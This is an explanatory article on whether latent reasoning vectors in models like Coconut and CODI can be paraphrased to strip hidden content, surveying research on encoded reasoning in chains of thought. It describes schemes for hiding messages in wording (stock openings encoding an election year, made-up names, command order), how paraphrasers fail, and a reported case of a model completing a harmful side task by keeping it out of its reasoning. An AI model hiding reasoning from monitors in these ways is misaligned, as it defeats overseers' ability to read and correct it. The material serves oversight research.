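# Can latent reasoning vectors be paraphrased or put into a standard form, as written reasoning can?

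## Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

Large language models solve hard problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A person or a second model can read these steps, and software can reword them. If a model has hidden a message in its choice of words, a paraphrase destroys most of the message but keeps the meaning of each step. Since late 2024 researchers have also built models whose intermediate steps are not text but latent vectors, lists of numbers that the model feeds back to itself. A vector has no wording to change, so it is an open question what operation, if any, could remove a hidden message from it and keep its meaning.

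### One step in words, one step in vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work on latent reasoning, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It stores an embedding for each token, a vector that represents the token at the input. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers.

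The embeddings of the text so far pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector, called a hidden state, at every position. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state at the last position, *h*, by an output matrix, *W*. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so *Wh* contains one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, softmax(*Wh*). The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one.

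In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic questions, John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches. Each cut costs 100 dollars, and the task is to find his cost for a year. The written solution in the training data is 4−2=2, 2/.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300. Suppose a model has written "4−2=". The hidden state at the equals sign makes "2" the likely next token, and it may also contain a good deal of information about what to do with the 2 afterwards. The model scores the vocabulary, the software draws "2", and the embedding of "2" becomes the next input. That embedding is the same whatever else the hidden state contained. Later positions can still use information from earlier ones through attention, the mechanism that connects positions, but each layer has access only to what lower layers computed there, so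 the final hidden state affects later steps only through the token it helped to choose.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Instead of choosing a token and looking up its embedding, the model takes its final hidden state directly as its next input. This is possible because the hidden state has the same number of entries as an embedding. The input then consists of the question's embeddings followed by the latent vectors in order. One special token marks the start of the latent vectors and another marks the end, after which the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. The researchers fixed the number of vectors in advance. They also tried using a small classifier to determine when to stop, which worked about as well.

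Two things disappear along with the token. One is the rounding: no step forces the hidden state onto one of 50,257 options. The other is chance, since a latent step involves no random draw and the same question yields the same vectors every time. It is still possible to multiply a latent vector by the output matrix and see which tokens it favours, a technique known as the vocabulary readout or logit lens, but the model does not use the result. (Some related designs feed back a weighted average of vocabulary embeddings, a "soft token", in place of the hidden state.)

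### How Coconut and CODI learn

An ordinary language model cannot do this without further training, because it has never received its own hidden states as input. Coconut's training therefore starts from written reasoning and removes it in stages. For arithmetic, two vectors replace each written step. In the grass problem, the model first trains on all four written steps, then on two vectors and the last three steps, then on four vectors and the last two steps, then on six vectors and the last step. The final stage removes the last step without adding vectors, so the model goes straight from the six vectors to the answer.

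At every stage, the training objective scores only the text that comes after the vectors. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains a vector to help predict that text, not to compress the sentence it replaced. A useful vector might therefore hold the sentence's content, or something else that predicts the text better. The curriculum still matters a great deal. When the researchers trained Coconut directly on the final stage, it solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems, fewer than the 16.5% solved by a model trained to answer without reasoning.

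*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), introduced two months after Coconut, drops the stages. It uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, but here the same network is both teacher and student. As teacher, it reads the question and learns to write the reasoning and the answer. As student, it reads the question, produces six latent vectors and learns to write the answer. A third term in the objective measures the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", averaged over all layers, and training reduces this difference. The idea is that the teacher's hidden state at the colon encodes the whole written argument, so a student that reaches the same state has done equivalent work.

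Without that third term, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. The researchers also had to delete the last written step from the teacher's text, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from it and its hidden state would contain little information about the reasoning. With the step left in, accuracy was 31.7%.

The other difference from Coconut is that CODI passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network and a normalisation, which rescales the numbers, before using it as the next input. *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes such networks as a way to fit the model's output vectors to the form it takes as input. The gain is modest, since CODI still reached 42.5% without the network.

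### What the first models achieved

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2 with three sets of problems. GSM8K contains arithmetic problems. ProntoQA gives statements about invented categories, such as "every zumpus is a gorpus" and "every gorpus is a rompus", and asks whether a conclusion such as "Stella is floral" is true or false. ProsQA, which the researchers built, also uses nonsense words but includes many more statements that don't lead to the answer. A typical question lists about two dozen statements and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Only "lempus" follows from the statements, through "Tom is a terpus", "every terpus is a brimpus" and "every brimpus is a lempus".

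| Task | Answer only | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| ProsQA | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Latent reasoning scored lower than written reasoning on arithmetic but almost 20 points higher on ProsQA. It was faster on all three benchmarks, taking 0.09 seconds per GSM8K problem, compared with 0.26 seconds for written reasoning.

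Most of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA seems to come from its training schedule. In a control run by Hao and colleagues, a model that went through the same curriculum without vectors scored 95.5%. They nevertheless took the ProsQA result as evidence for the vectors, arguing that a vector can keep several branches of the puzzle open at once, while a written step has to commit to one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, later found that models rarely need their latent vectors on such puzzles. The gap between Coconut and written reasoning also depends on the base model. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA by 98.0% to 74.2% with GPT-2, and by 97.6% to 95.2% with the larger Llama-3.2-1B.

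These are early results on tiny models, and the method did not scale smoothly to larger ones. On Llama 3-8B, Coconut solved 43.6% of GSM8K problems, barely more than the 42.2% the same model solved by answering directly. CODI did better, nearly matching written reasoning on GPT-2 (43.7% against 44.1%), though it trailed on Llama-3.2-1B (55.6% against 61.6%). The research models have stayed small since. The largest in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of how latent steps influence one another, was a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Any loss of capability measured on such models is a weak guide to what a frontier model would lose.

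### How much room each channel has

A latent vector could carry far more information than a token. A GPT-2 token is one of 50,257 options, so it conveys at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. A GPT-2 latent vector has 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a common format for running such models, the vector could carry up to 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much.

That measures capacity, not how much of it the model uses. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay that makes the same comparison ("neuralese" is a nickname for machine reasoning in a form people cannot read), warns that the theoretical ratio need not hold in practice. The GSM8K results support this. Coconut's six vectors can hold 73,728 bits. The written solutions, including the answer, average 25 tokens, or at most 390 bits, yet they led to more correct answers. A network may respond to only a few features of a vector and ignore small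 differences in the rest. Tokens also carry less information than their maximum, because much of any text is predictable.

Even a small fraction of a vector's capacity, though, could hide a lot of content. One per cent of a GPT-2 vector's nominal capacity is about 123 bits per step, as much as eight freely chosen tokens can carry.

### Whether any deployed model reasons this way

As of 5 December 2026, no deployed frontier model has been publicly confirmed to pass latent vectors from one reasoning step to the next the way Coconut and CODI do. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer.

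The survey by Chen and colleagues distinguishes looping from Coconut's design. Coconut adds latent vectors to the sequence in positions where tokens would otherwise go. A looped model passes its hidden states through some of its layers several times before it produces each ordinary token. It can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more unwritten computation between tokens.

OpenAI has neither published Astra's architecture nor denied the report. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how far it can think before it has to write something down, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra must still do much of its reasoning in text. Three months later, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover,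 2026) still described Astra only as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves than those of earlier models, according to a passage from its system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, found no evidence that looping is the reason, and thinks it more likely that stronger models make fewer mistakes and need to write out less of their reasoning. A broader study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), points to several causes. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Its authors expect monitoring through the chain of thought to get harder as models improve.

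This worries people because reading the reasoning is one of the few oversight methods that already works. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper whose authors include Pachocki and researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conceded that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, but asked frontier developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Investigators have since relied on it. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn (2026) for *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. Several experts in Kahn's article were less troubled by Astra itself than by the precedent. They feared that competitors would copy the technique and extend it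 until no readable steps remained.

In a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Astra*, Pachocki agrees that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting weaker, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". On that view, rejecting latent designs would not be enough to preserve monitoring. Adopting them would still make its loss far more abrupt, and developers have an obvious motive to do so, since Coconut took about a third of the time that written reasoning did on GSM8K.

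## How paraphrasing removes hidden content from written reasoning

An overseer can learn what a model is doing from its chain of thought only if the words carry nothing besides their ordinary meaning. Most steps can be worded in several equally good ways, so a model could use its choice of wording to record an intermediate result and then use that result a few sentences later. Researchers call this encoded reasoning, which the model can use but a human reader cannot recover.

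Ordinary training could encourage models to hide their reasoning. Developers reward correct answers, and they may also penalise reasoning steps that take too long or that users dislike. A model under both pressures does best if it takes such a step without showing it. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) showed that a model can learn to do this, and they tested rewording by another model as a remedy. They also devised a way to measure how much hidden content survives the rewording, which would suit a filter for latent vectors too.

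### A reasoning step inside an opening sentence

Roger and Greenblatt gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions along with a short biography of the person asking. The biography stated the user's birth year and whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. If a user was born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22, then to give the answer the user wants to hear, the model has to add the numbers to get 1972, recall that the Republican Richard Nixon won that year, and conclude that the user is probably conservative.

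The researchers trained several versions of the model on 2,000 examples each. A version that answered directly agreed with the user 54% of the time, little better than chance. Another version began each answer with one of 18 stock sentences, one for every presidential election from 1952 to 2020. The sentence for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." This version agreed with the user 80% of the time, although its text didn't mention a date, a president or the user's politics.

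The opening sentence helps because it splits a long calculation into two short ones. The model first computes the year and writes the matching sentence. It can then read the year from that sentence and use it to infer the user's politics. A choice among 18 sentences carries log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits, enough to store the one number the model needs.

As a control, the researchers trained a version that opened with one of the same 18 sentences, chosen at random. It did no better than the direct version, so the extra words alone do not explain the gain. The 80% is an average over six training runs, and in two of them the model did not learn to use the code accurately.

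The researchers taught the code by example, so the experiment shows that encoded reasoning is possible but not whether models would invent it. Roger and Greenblatt doubted that 2023 models did, citing a finding by Lanham and colleagues that rewording a model's reasoning on math and logic problems hardly affected its answers. They were concerned about stronger models. A model can carry out only about as many consecutive steps between written tokens as it has layers. But if it can store results in its wording, it can continue unreadable reasoning across the whole text, for as many steps as the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens.

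### Measuring what gets through

No available model hid its reasoning unprompted, so Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden content of any kind could survive paraphrasing. Their test has four steps.

1. An encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, *M*, and writes an answer with the bits hidden in it.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, trying to keep its meaning.
3. A decoder, which knows the hiding scheme, reads the rewritten answer and tries to recover *M*.
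4. A judge scores the answer before and after the rewriting.

The judge's scores ensure that neither a hiding scheme nor a paraphraser counts as successful if it ruins the model's answers. Training would eliminate such a scheme, and nobody would use such a paraphraser. The encoders and decoders were programs that could call language models and share secrets set beforehand. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that such programs can hide more than a model could learn to hide by itself, which would make the amount that survived paraphrasing a cautiously high estimate of what a model could get through.

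That amount is the hidden capacity. In information theory it is the mutual information between the message sent and the message recovered, meaning the number of bits by which the decoder's output reduces uncertainty about *M*. Roger and Greenblatt estimated it with the formula

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)).

Here *n* is the length of the message in bits, and *f* is the fraction of trials in which the decoder recovers it perfectly. The uncertainty about the message is *n* bits before decoding. The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains afterwards, assuming the decoder is right with probability *f* and otherwise returns any of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong strings with equal probability. For a 4-bit message, *C* is 4 if the decoder always recovers it, about 1 if it does so half the time, and zero if it does so one time in sixteen, the rate expected from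 random guessing.

The formula counts a message with a single wrong bit as a total loss, so it somewhat understates the true capacity, though the researchers tried two other estimates and the choice made little difference. It matters more for interpreting the results that *C* is an average. For long messages it is close to *f* times *n*, so a capacity of about 1.2 bits can mean that one answer in twenty carries a full 30-bit message and the rest carry nothing.

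### What rewording removed, and what it cost

Roger and Greenblatt tested six ways to hide a message. They adapted two from watermarking, which nudges a model's choice of tokens into a pattern that software can detect. For the other four, they instructed GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, for example, to begin with one of 16 stock phrases, state an invented age, or work the message into a made-up name.

GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answers in two ways. The simple paraphraser was given only the answer and was meant to keep all the information in it. The "context-aware" paraphraser was also given the question and was meant to keep only what was relevant to it. For example, if a chatbot begins an answer about exercise by saying it is 37 years old, a simple paraphrase will keep the age and any message it encodes, while a context-aware paraphrase can drop both.

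Some schemes hid several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always cut this to below 2 bits per answer, which corresponds to the paper's main result of at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 English words). At that rate, encoding the election year from the sycophancy experiment would take about 1.4 kilobytes of text. Without paraphrasing, the model encoded it in one sentence.

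The researchers also estimated the entropy of the answers, which measures how much freedom a model has in choosing its text. Llama 2's answers to open-ended questions had 783 bits of entropy in 1,274 characters, or around 600 bits per kilobyte. After paraphrasing, hidden messages could therefore use about 0.5% of that freedom.

Made-up names were the hardest to remove, because a paraphraser often cannot tell whether an unfamiliar name is real. Roger and Greenblatt give a simple argument for why rewording alone has trouble removing hidden content. Suppose an answer contains *n* hidden bits, the intended reader notices each with probability *q*, and the paraphraser independently notices and removes each with the same probability. A bit gets through only if the reader would notice it and the paraphraser misses it, so the capacity is about *nq*(1 − *q*). With 30 bits and *q* at 90%, the capacity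 is still 2.7 bits.

They therefore added a second defence, a model that scores how suspicious each answer looks, and penalised high scores. This ruled out the most blatant messages. An encoder that checked its own answers and replaced the suspicious ones still got an average of 2 bits through. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte assumes both context-aware paraphrasing and a penalty for abnormal text.

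How much paraphrasing reduced performance depended on the kind of text. On AQUA-RAT mathematics questions, GPT-3.5's paraphrases of GPT-4's answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. They also scored higher than answers in which GPT-3.5 wrote new reasoning with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so the paraphrases preserved useful reasoning from GPT-4 as well as its final answer. On open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, paraphrasing reduced performance by 8%, measured by how often a judge preferred the answer to a reference answer. Roger and Greenblatt expected larger losses where the exact wording matters, as in poetry.

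The mathematics result is limited because the judge, GPT-4, rated how good the written explanation looked and ignored whether the final answer was right. Also, the paraphraser reworded answers only after they were finished, so the experiment did not measure whether GPT-4 could have continued reasoning from reworded steps.

In October 2023, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added only about 5% to the price of running GPT-4. But passing all the output through GPT-3.5-Turbo lengthened the wait by half, because it was only about twice as fast as GPT-4.

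### A weaker model that moves second

A weaker model is used to paraphrase a stronger model's reasoning because it is easier to trust. A model too weak to decode a hidden message cannot deliberately preserve it, whereas a more capable one could, either to cooperate with the stronger model or because it treats the message as part of the meaning. Rewording is also easier than solving the original problem, so a weaker model can often do it without much loss.

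Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser also has the advantage of being trained last. In the deployment they imagine, developers train it after fixing the strong model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the strong model's hidden code depends on some quirk of an earlier paraphraser, developers can train the quirk away, and the strong model cannot adapt. Roger and Greenblatt therefore left out hiding schemes that attack the paraphraser directly, such as text designed to make it disobey its instructions. But they did not train a paraphraser to resist such attacks, so they are assuming that such training would work. The advantage presumably disappears if developers keep training the strong model with the same paraphraser in place, since the model could then learn what gets past it.

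This arrangement also depends on the trusted model not being much weaker than the model it paraphrases. GPT-3.5 could follow GPT-4's mathematics, but if the best model developers trust falls far behind the best one they use, its paraphrases may lose too much, or it may miss places where something could be hidden. On the other hand, Roger and Greenblatt's figures may overstate the danger, because programs written by people can use tools, such as secret keys agreed in advance, that a language model would find hard to reproduce in its own reasoning.

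### Looking for hidden content in Claude's reasoning

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model's performance depends on a code in its wording. If it does, destroying the wording should make the model perform worse. Fabien Roger ran such a test at Anthropic, described in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), on an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Roger had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase 10,000 of its correct mathematics scratchpads (Anthropic's word for the model's written reasoning).

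He then trained copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version before reinforcement learning, to reason in the style of the scratchpads, one copy on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the originals had worked because of hidden content, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two copies scored very close to each other on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a statistical uncertainty of about one percentage point on each score. Training on scratchpads that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had paraphrased in separate chunks gave slightly worse results.

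Two further versions, trained to test whether the words mattered at all, both did badly. One learned from empty scratchpads, and the other learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave it time to compute without writing any reasoning.

The paraphraser might have left part of a code intact, so equal scores do not prove that the code was absent. Roger allowed for this roughly by estimating that the paraphrases very likely broke at least a fifth of any link between the form of the text and its later content. If so, encoded reasoning could account for at most about five times the observed gap, or some 7 percentage points, whereas having no written reasoning lowered scores by more than 50 points. He acknowledged that the argument is only a sketch, because a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the benefit.

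Roger also tried having the paraphraser reword each paragraph before the model continues from it, which is much closer to what a filter for latent vectors would have to do. But just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks reduced its accuracy on MATH by 7%, before any rewording. Because a drop after rewording might have reflected distraction rather than the loss of a hidden code, he compared retrained copies instead. The near-zero loss of performance in his main result therefore applies to a model trained on paraphrases from the start. We still know little about how much performance an existing model would lose if it were interrupted to have its thoughts reworded.

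Anthropic repeated the test in April 2026 on a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published the result in its system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. The researchers used 9,000 mathematics transcripts from reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser. The copies trained on original and paraphrased scratchpads again performed almost identically. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, both scored about 86% on an internal benchmark, and a copy trained with empty scratchpads scored 16%. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had passed the same kind of test, according to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

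The Mythos Preview test covered only mathematics. Anthropic ran it on an earlier checkpoint to save effort, but that checkpoint had already been through most of the reinforcement learning. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no paraphrase test. It does list a test of how well the model can control what it writes while reasoning, and Anthropic reported that the model was among the most capable it had tested at this.

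None of these tests included a Claude model known to encode its reasoning, so they could not confirm that paraphrasing would have exposed one. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, supplied that missing check on a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They trained it on three kinds of puzzle, with 5,000 examples of each, in which a fixed codebook had replaced the numbers and key terms in the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased the reasoning, and the researchers compared the probability of the model's answer before and after. Their "paraphrasability" score is

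(log *p*₂ − log *p*₁) / −(log *p*₂ + log *p*₁),

where *p*₁ is the answer's probability after the original reasoning and *p*₂ its probability after the paraphrase. A score near zero means that the wording hardly matters. If the probability falls from 90% to 10%, the score is about −0.91.

This score and two related ones distinguished the models trained to encode from models with other faults, such as inventing reasoning to justify an answer already chosen. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the paraphraser gave similar scores. So the method can find at least a crude code that researchers have put there. A strong model that developed its own code under pressure might use one that is much harder to notice than replaced numbers.

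Rewording also has no effect on thoughts that a model never writes down. Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview card that although the model's reasoning probably contains no encoded content, the model may not always write down what a monitor needs to know. In one set of tests, researchers told models to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4 to 5% of attempts, more than any earlier Claude model. It did so by keeping the side task out of its reasoning.

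### What survives a paraphrase

Even in written text, a paraphraser can remove a hidden message only if it can replace the text that carries it. In one of two kinds of failure that Roger and Greenblatt describe, the paraphraser understands the text but cannot produce a suitable substitute. When a model explains an abstract idea, its choice of one example out of hundreds may carry a message. To remove the message, the paraphraser would have to find a different example and rewrite the explanation around it, which may be beyond a weaker model. A large prime number in cryptographic software is a more extreme case. The paraphraser may well identify the number as a possible hidden message, but it cannot reword a prime, and it may be unable to generate another.

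The other kind of failure occurs when the paraphraser does not understand the text well enough to know what it can change. For example, two successive commands in a program can sometimes be swapped without affecting the result, so their order can encode one bit of hidden information. Telling whether the swap is safe may require deep knowledge of the rest of the program.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest fixing this by limiting the model's free choices before its text is paraphrased. An evaluator could penalise the model for using an unusual example when a standard one exists, such as the first example in the Wikipedia article on the subject, or for using a prime that does not come from a common cryptographic library. Coding rules could fix the order of commands wherever the order is optional. These measures become harder to apply as the work becomes more original, because a model with a new idea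 has no standard example to copy.

Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) have since confirmed in *Hand and Brain*, using models trained for the purpose, that content survives paraphrasing when it is carried by a text's meaning instead of its wording. Better paraphrasing would not solve this, because a paraphrase must preserve meaning.

### Why the method suits text

Paraphrasing works on written reasoning because of three properties of text, and it fails where one of them is missing.

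GPT-3.5 could reword GPT-4's explanations because both models had learned the same public language, and a judge who knew that language could check whether the rewording had kept the content. But when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased reasoning written in a private code in Liu and colleagues' experiment, nothing required it to preserve the code, so it could break the code while following its instructions.

Most meanings can also be worded in several ways. This lets a model hide a message in its choice of wording, and it lets a paraphraser remove the message by changing that choice. Suppose a model writes a numbered list when it intends to use an equation next and a bulleted list otherwise. If the paraphraser always swapped the two styles, the lists would still carry the message, and a model could learn the reversed code. Choosing the style at random would erase the message, and so would always using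 bullets. Always using bullets is a simple case of canonicalization, which maps all messages with the same meaning to one standard form. Roger's paraphraser followed standardization rules and also drew its words at random, so the same scratchpad could come out differently each time.

The last requirement is an independent rewriter, whose choices of wording do not depend on the hidden message, *M*. If the rewritten text, *A*₂, depends only on the original's meaning, *S*, and the paraphraser's own random choices, then the data-processing inequality guarantees that *I*(*M*; *A*₂) ≤ *I*(*M*; *S*), where *I* is mutual information. The new text can therefore reveal no more about the message than the meaning does. Real paraphrasers break this assumption whenever they copy an odd phrase or keep the original order of points. A paraphraser related to the author is particularly risky because the two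 may have learned the same habits. Readers raised this objection to using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase Claude 3.7's scratchpads. Roger thought it very unlikely that the older model could recognise and keep a hidden code, but agreed that an unrelated paraphraser would have been better.

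## What it would mean to paraphrase a vector

Paraphrasing and canonicalization both require knowing which messages mean the same thing. Suppose we had sorted all possible latent vectors into equivalence classes, or groups of vectors with the same meaning. A canonicalizer would replace every vector in a class with the same fixed member. A paraphraser would replace each vector with a random member of its class, using the same probabilities for every vector in that class.

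In the grass-cutting problem, a model might have 16 vectors that all stand for "the grass grows 2 inches between cuts". By choosing among them, it could pass 4 hidden bits to its next step. A canonicalizer would turn all 16 into the same vector, and a paraphraser would replace whichever vector it was given with one of the 16 at random. Either way, the next step would receive the 2 inches and none of the 4 bits. The paraphraser has to choose from all 16 to remove every hidden bit. If the vectors formed a circle and the paraphraser chose only among the original vector and its two neighbours, log₂(16/3) ≈ 2.4 of the 4 bits could still get through.

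Everyday language roughly defines these classes for text, but nobody has defined them for vectors. What a filter can remove depends on how the classes are defined.

### Why the model's own behaviour is the wrong standard

Two vectors could be called equivalent if the model behaves identically after receiving either one. Let *B*(*v*) be the probability distribution over what the model writes after receiving *v*. A canonicalizer *c* built on this standard replaces *v* with *c*(*v*), where *B*(*c*(*v*)) = *B*(*v*) by definition, so it does not reduce the model's capability.

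It also removes no hidden content that the model can use. Suppose a model uses one vector for a conservative user and another for a liberal user, and later gives them different answers. The two vectors then belong to different classes, so the filter does not merge them. For any hidden message *M*, *I*(*M*; *B*(*c*(*v*))) = *I*(*M*; *B*(*v*)), so the message affects the model's behaviour exactly as much as before.

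Paraphrasing text works because it ignores distinctions that matter to the model. In Roger and Greenblatt's sycophancy experiment, the 18 stock openings were interchangeable by an outside reader's standard, but not to the model trained on them.

A behavioural filter would at least remove differences that the model currently ignores. That has some value, because the model could learn to use those differences in later training, or another model that receives the vectors might already be able to read them. If developers built the filter first and left it unchanged during further training, the model could not start using the differences it removes, for a hidden code or anything else. But the filter would preserve any hidden code the model already had.

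A filter that merged only identical vectors would have almost nothing to merge. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give a standard transformer different final hidden states. Their proof relies on the hidden state being a very smooth function of the model's weights. Two prompts can therefore produce the same state only for a set of weights so small that random initialization and ordinary training avoid it with probability one. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models, though they note that developers can force collisions deliberately by quantization, which means rounding the numbers. Coconut feeds back hidden states of this kind, so the filter would probably merge none of them.

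So a behavioural filter would have to accept nearly equal behaviour. That makes the boundaries between classes hard to define, because *v* may behave much like *v*′, and *v*′ much like *v*″, while *v* and *v*″ differ noticeably.

Models may have natural boundaries between groups of vectors that produce nearly the same output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the internal vectors that two prompts produce after a model's first layer. They moved from one vector to the other in small steps and measured how much the model's output changed. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They call the stretches with little change stable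 regions. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper with training.

The regions are not perfectly flat. The output changed at a steady rate between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which Janiak and colleagues interpret as a sign that both lie in the same region. A model could in principle learn to use that slope. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a related effect, in which a model's later layers brought its internal state most of the way back after it was pushed off course. Both studies examined how ordinary models process text, and neither tested latent reasoning or hidden messages.

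Replacing all the vectors in each stable region with a single vector might therefore do little harm to the model's performance, and it would remove many fine differences. But a code that the model already relies on would use vectors from different regions for different symbols, so the code would survive the replacement.

### Length normalization

It seems that a filter could discard a vector's length without losing anything. GPT-2 is a series of blocks, each of which first rescales its input to a standard size, so a block computes the same thing from *v* as from 2*v*. Setting every latent vector to the same length would be a very simple canonicalizer.

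Changing the vector's length still has some effect, because the vector also bypasses the block. The model adds the block's output, *f*(*v*), to the original vector and passes the sum, *v* + *f*(*v*), to the next block. If *v* is twice as long, *f*(*v*) stays the same but the sum becomes 2*v* + *f*(*v*), which points in a different direction, so rescaling the sum cannot undo the change. A longer input therefore makes the early blocks' outputs a smaller share of the sum. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each input before the first block, so doubling a latent vector changes the direction of even the first block's input.

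Length normalization would also remove very little from Coconut's vectors. As Hao and colleagues note, the hidden state passes through the model's final normalization layer before it returns as an input. That layer fixes the length, apart from a learned rescaling and offset that are the same for every vector, so a Coconut vector's direction almost completely determines its length. Even in a design where length varied freely, it would be only one of the 768 numbers needed to specify a vector.

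Fixing the length of latent vectors is more useful when the model is trained with noise added to them. Without a fixed length, the model could learn to make the vectors longer until the noise hardly mattered.

### References from outside the model

Task accuracy is the easiest outside reference to apply. Under this standard, two vectors are equivalent if the model reaches an equally good answer from either. A filter built on it could remove a plan unrelated to the task, but it would keep any unreadable reasoning that improves the answer. What the filter removes also depends on what the overseers count as a good answer. In the sycophancy experiment, the hidden election year raised the score because the score measured agreement with the user. If the score had instead rewarded answers that did not depend on the user's politics, the year would have been useless and the filter could have removed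 it.

Under a stricter standard, two vectors are equivalent if they have the same translation into ordinary language. This is closer to what overseers need, since they have to be able to read the reasoning. But translating a vector into words may also remove useful content that has no short verbal form. If a latent vector keeps several branches of a puzzle open, as Hao and colleagues argued, a sentence that names only one branch loses the others.

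Two vectors could also count as equivalent if a trusted second model responds to both in the same way. Separately trained models encode information in vectors differently, so the second model would need a way to translate the first model's vectors into its own, or it would have to be closely related to the first model, as its base model is. A closely related model is easier to build than a translation method, but it is more likely to share any hidden code the first model uses.

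Another option is to replace a vector with a similar one that is statistically typical of those the model produces. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a tool that could do this. They trained a diffusion model, a kind of network best known for generating images, on a billion internal vectors from a Llama model reading web text. To redraw a vector, they mix it half and half with random noise, and the diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps. The result is a slightly different but natural-looking vector, so the procedure resembles a random paraphraser.

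Redrawing the vectors in the middle layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model raised its prediction loss on ordinary text by only 0.05. The increase was 0.20 with a sparse autoencoder, a common interpretability tool that rebuilds each vector from a small number of learned features.

Luo and colleagues did not test whether hidden content survived, but one of their results suggests that much of it could. They used the same procedure on vectors they had pushed strongly towards a topic or personality trait. This made the text more fluent without removing the effect of the push, so a hidden signal of similar strength might well survive too. And if the diffusion model were trained on vectors that already contained a code, it would learn the code as a normal feature of those vectors.

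### How many bits a filter lets through

The number of possible outputs limits how much information a filter can let through, whatever the vectors mean. If a filter has *K* possible outputs, each output can carry at most log₂ *K* bits. A filter with as many outputs as GPT-2 has tokens would let through at most 15.6 bits per step, so six steps could carry six times as much.

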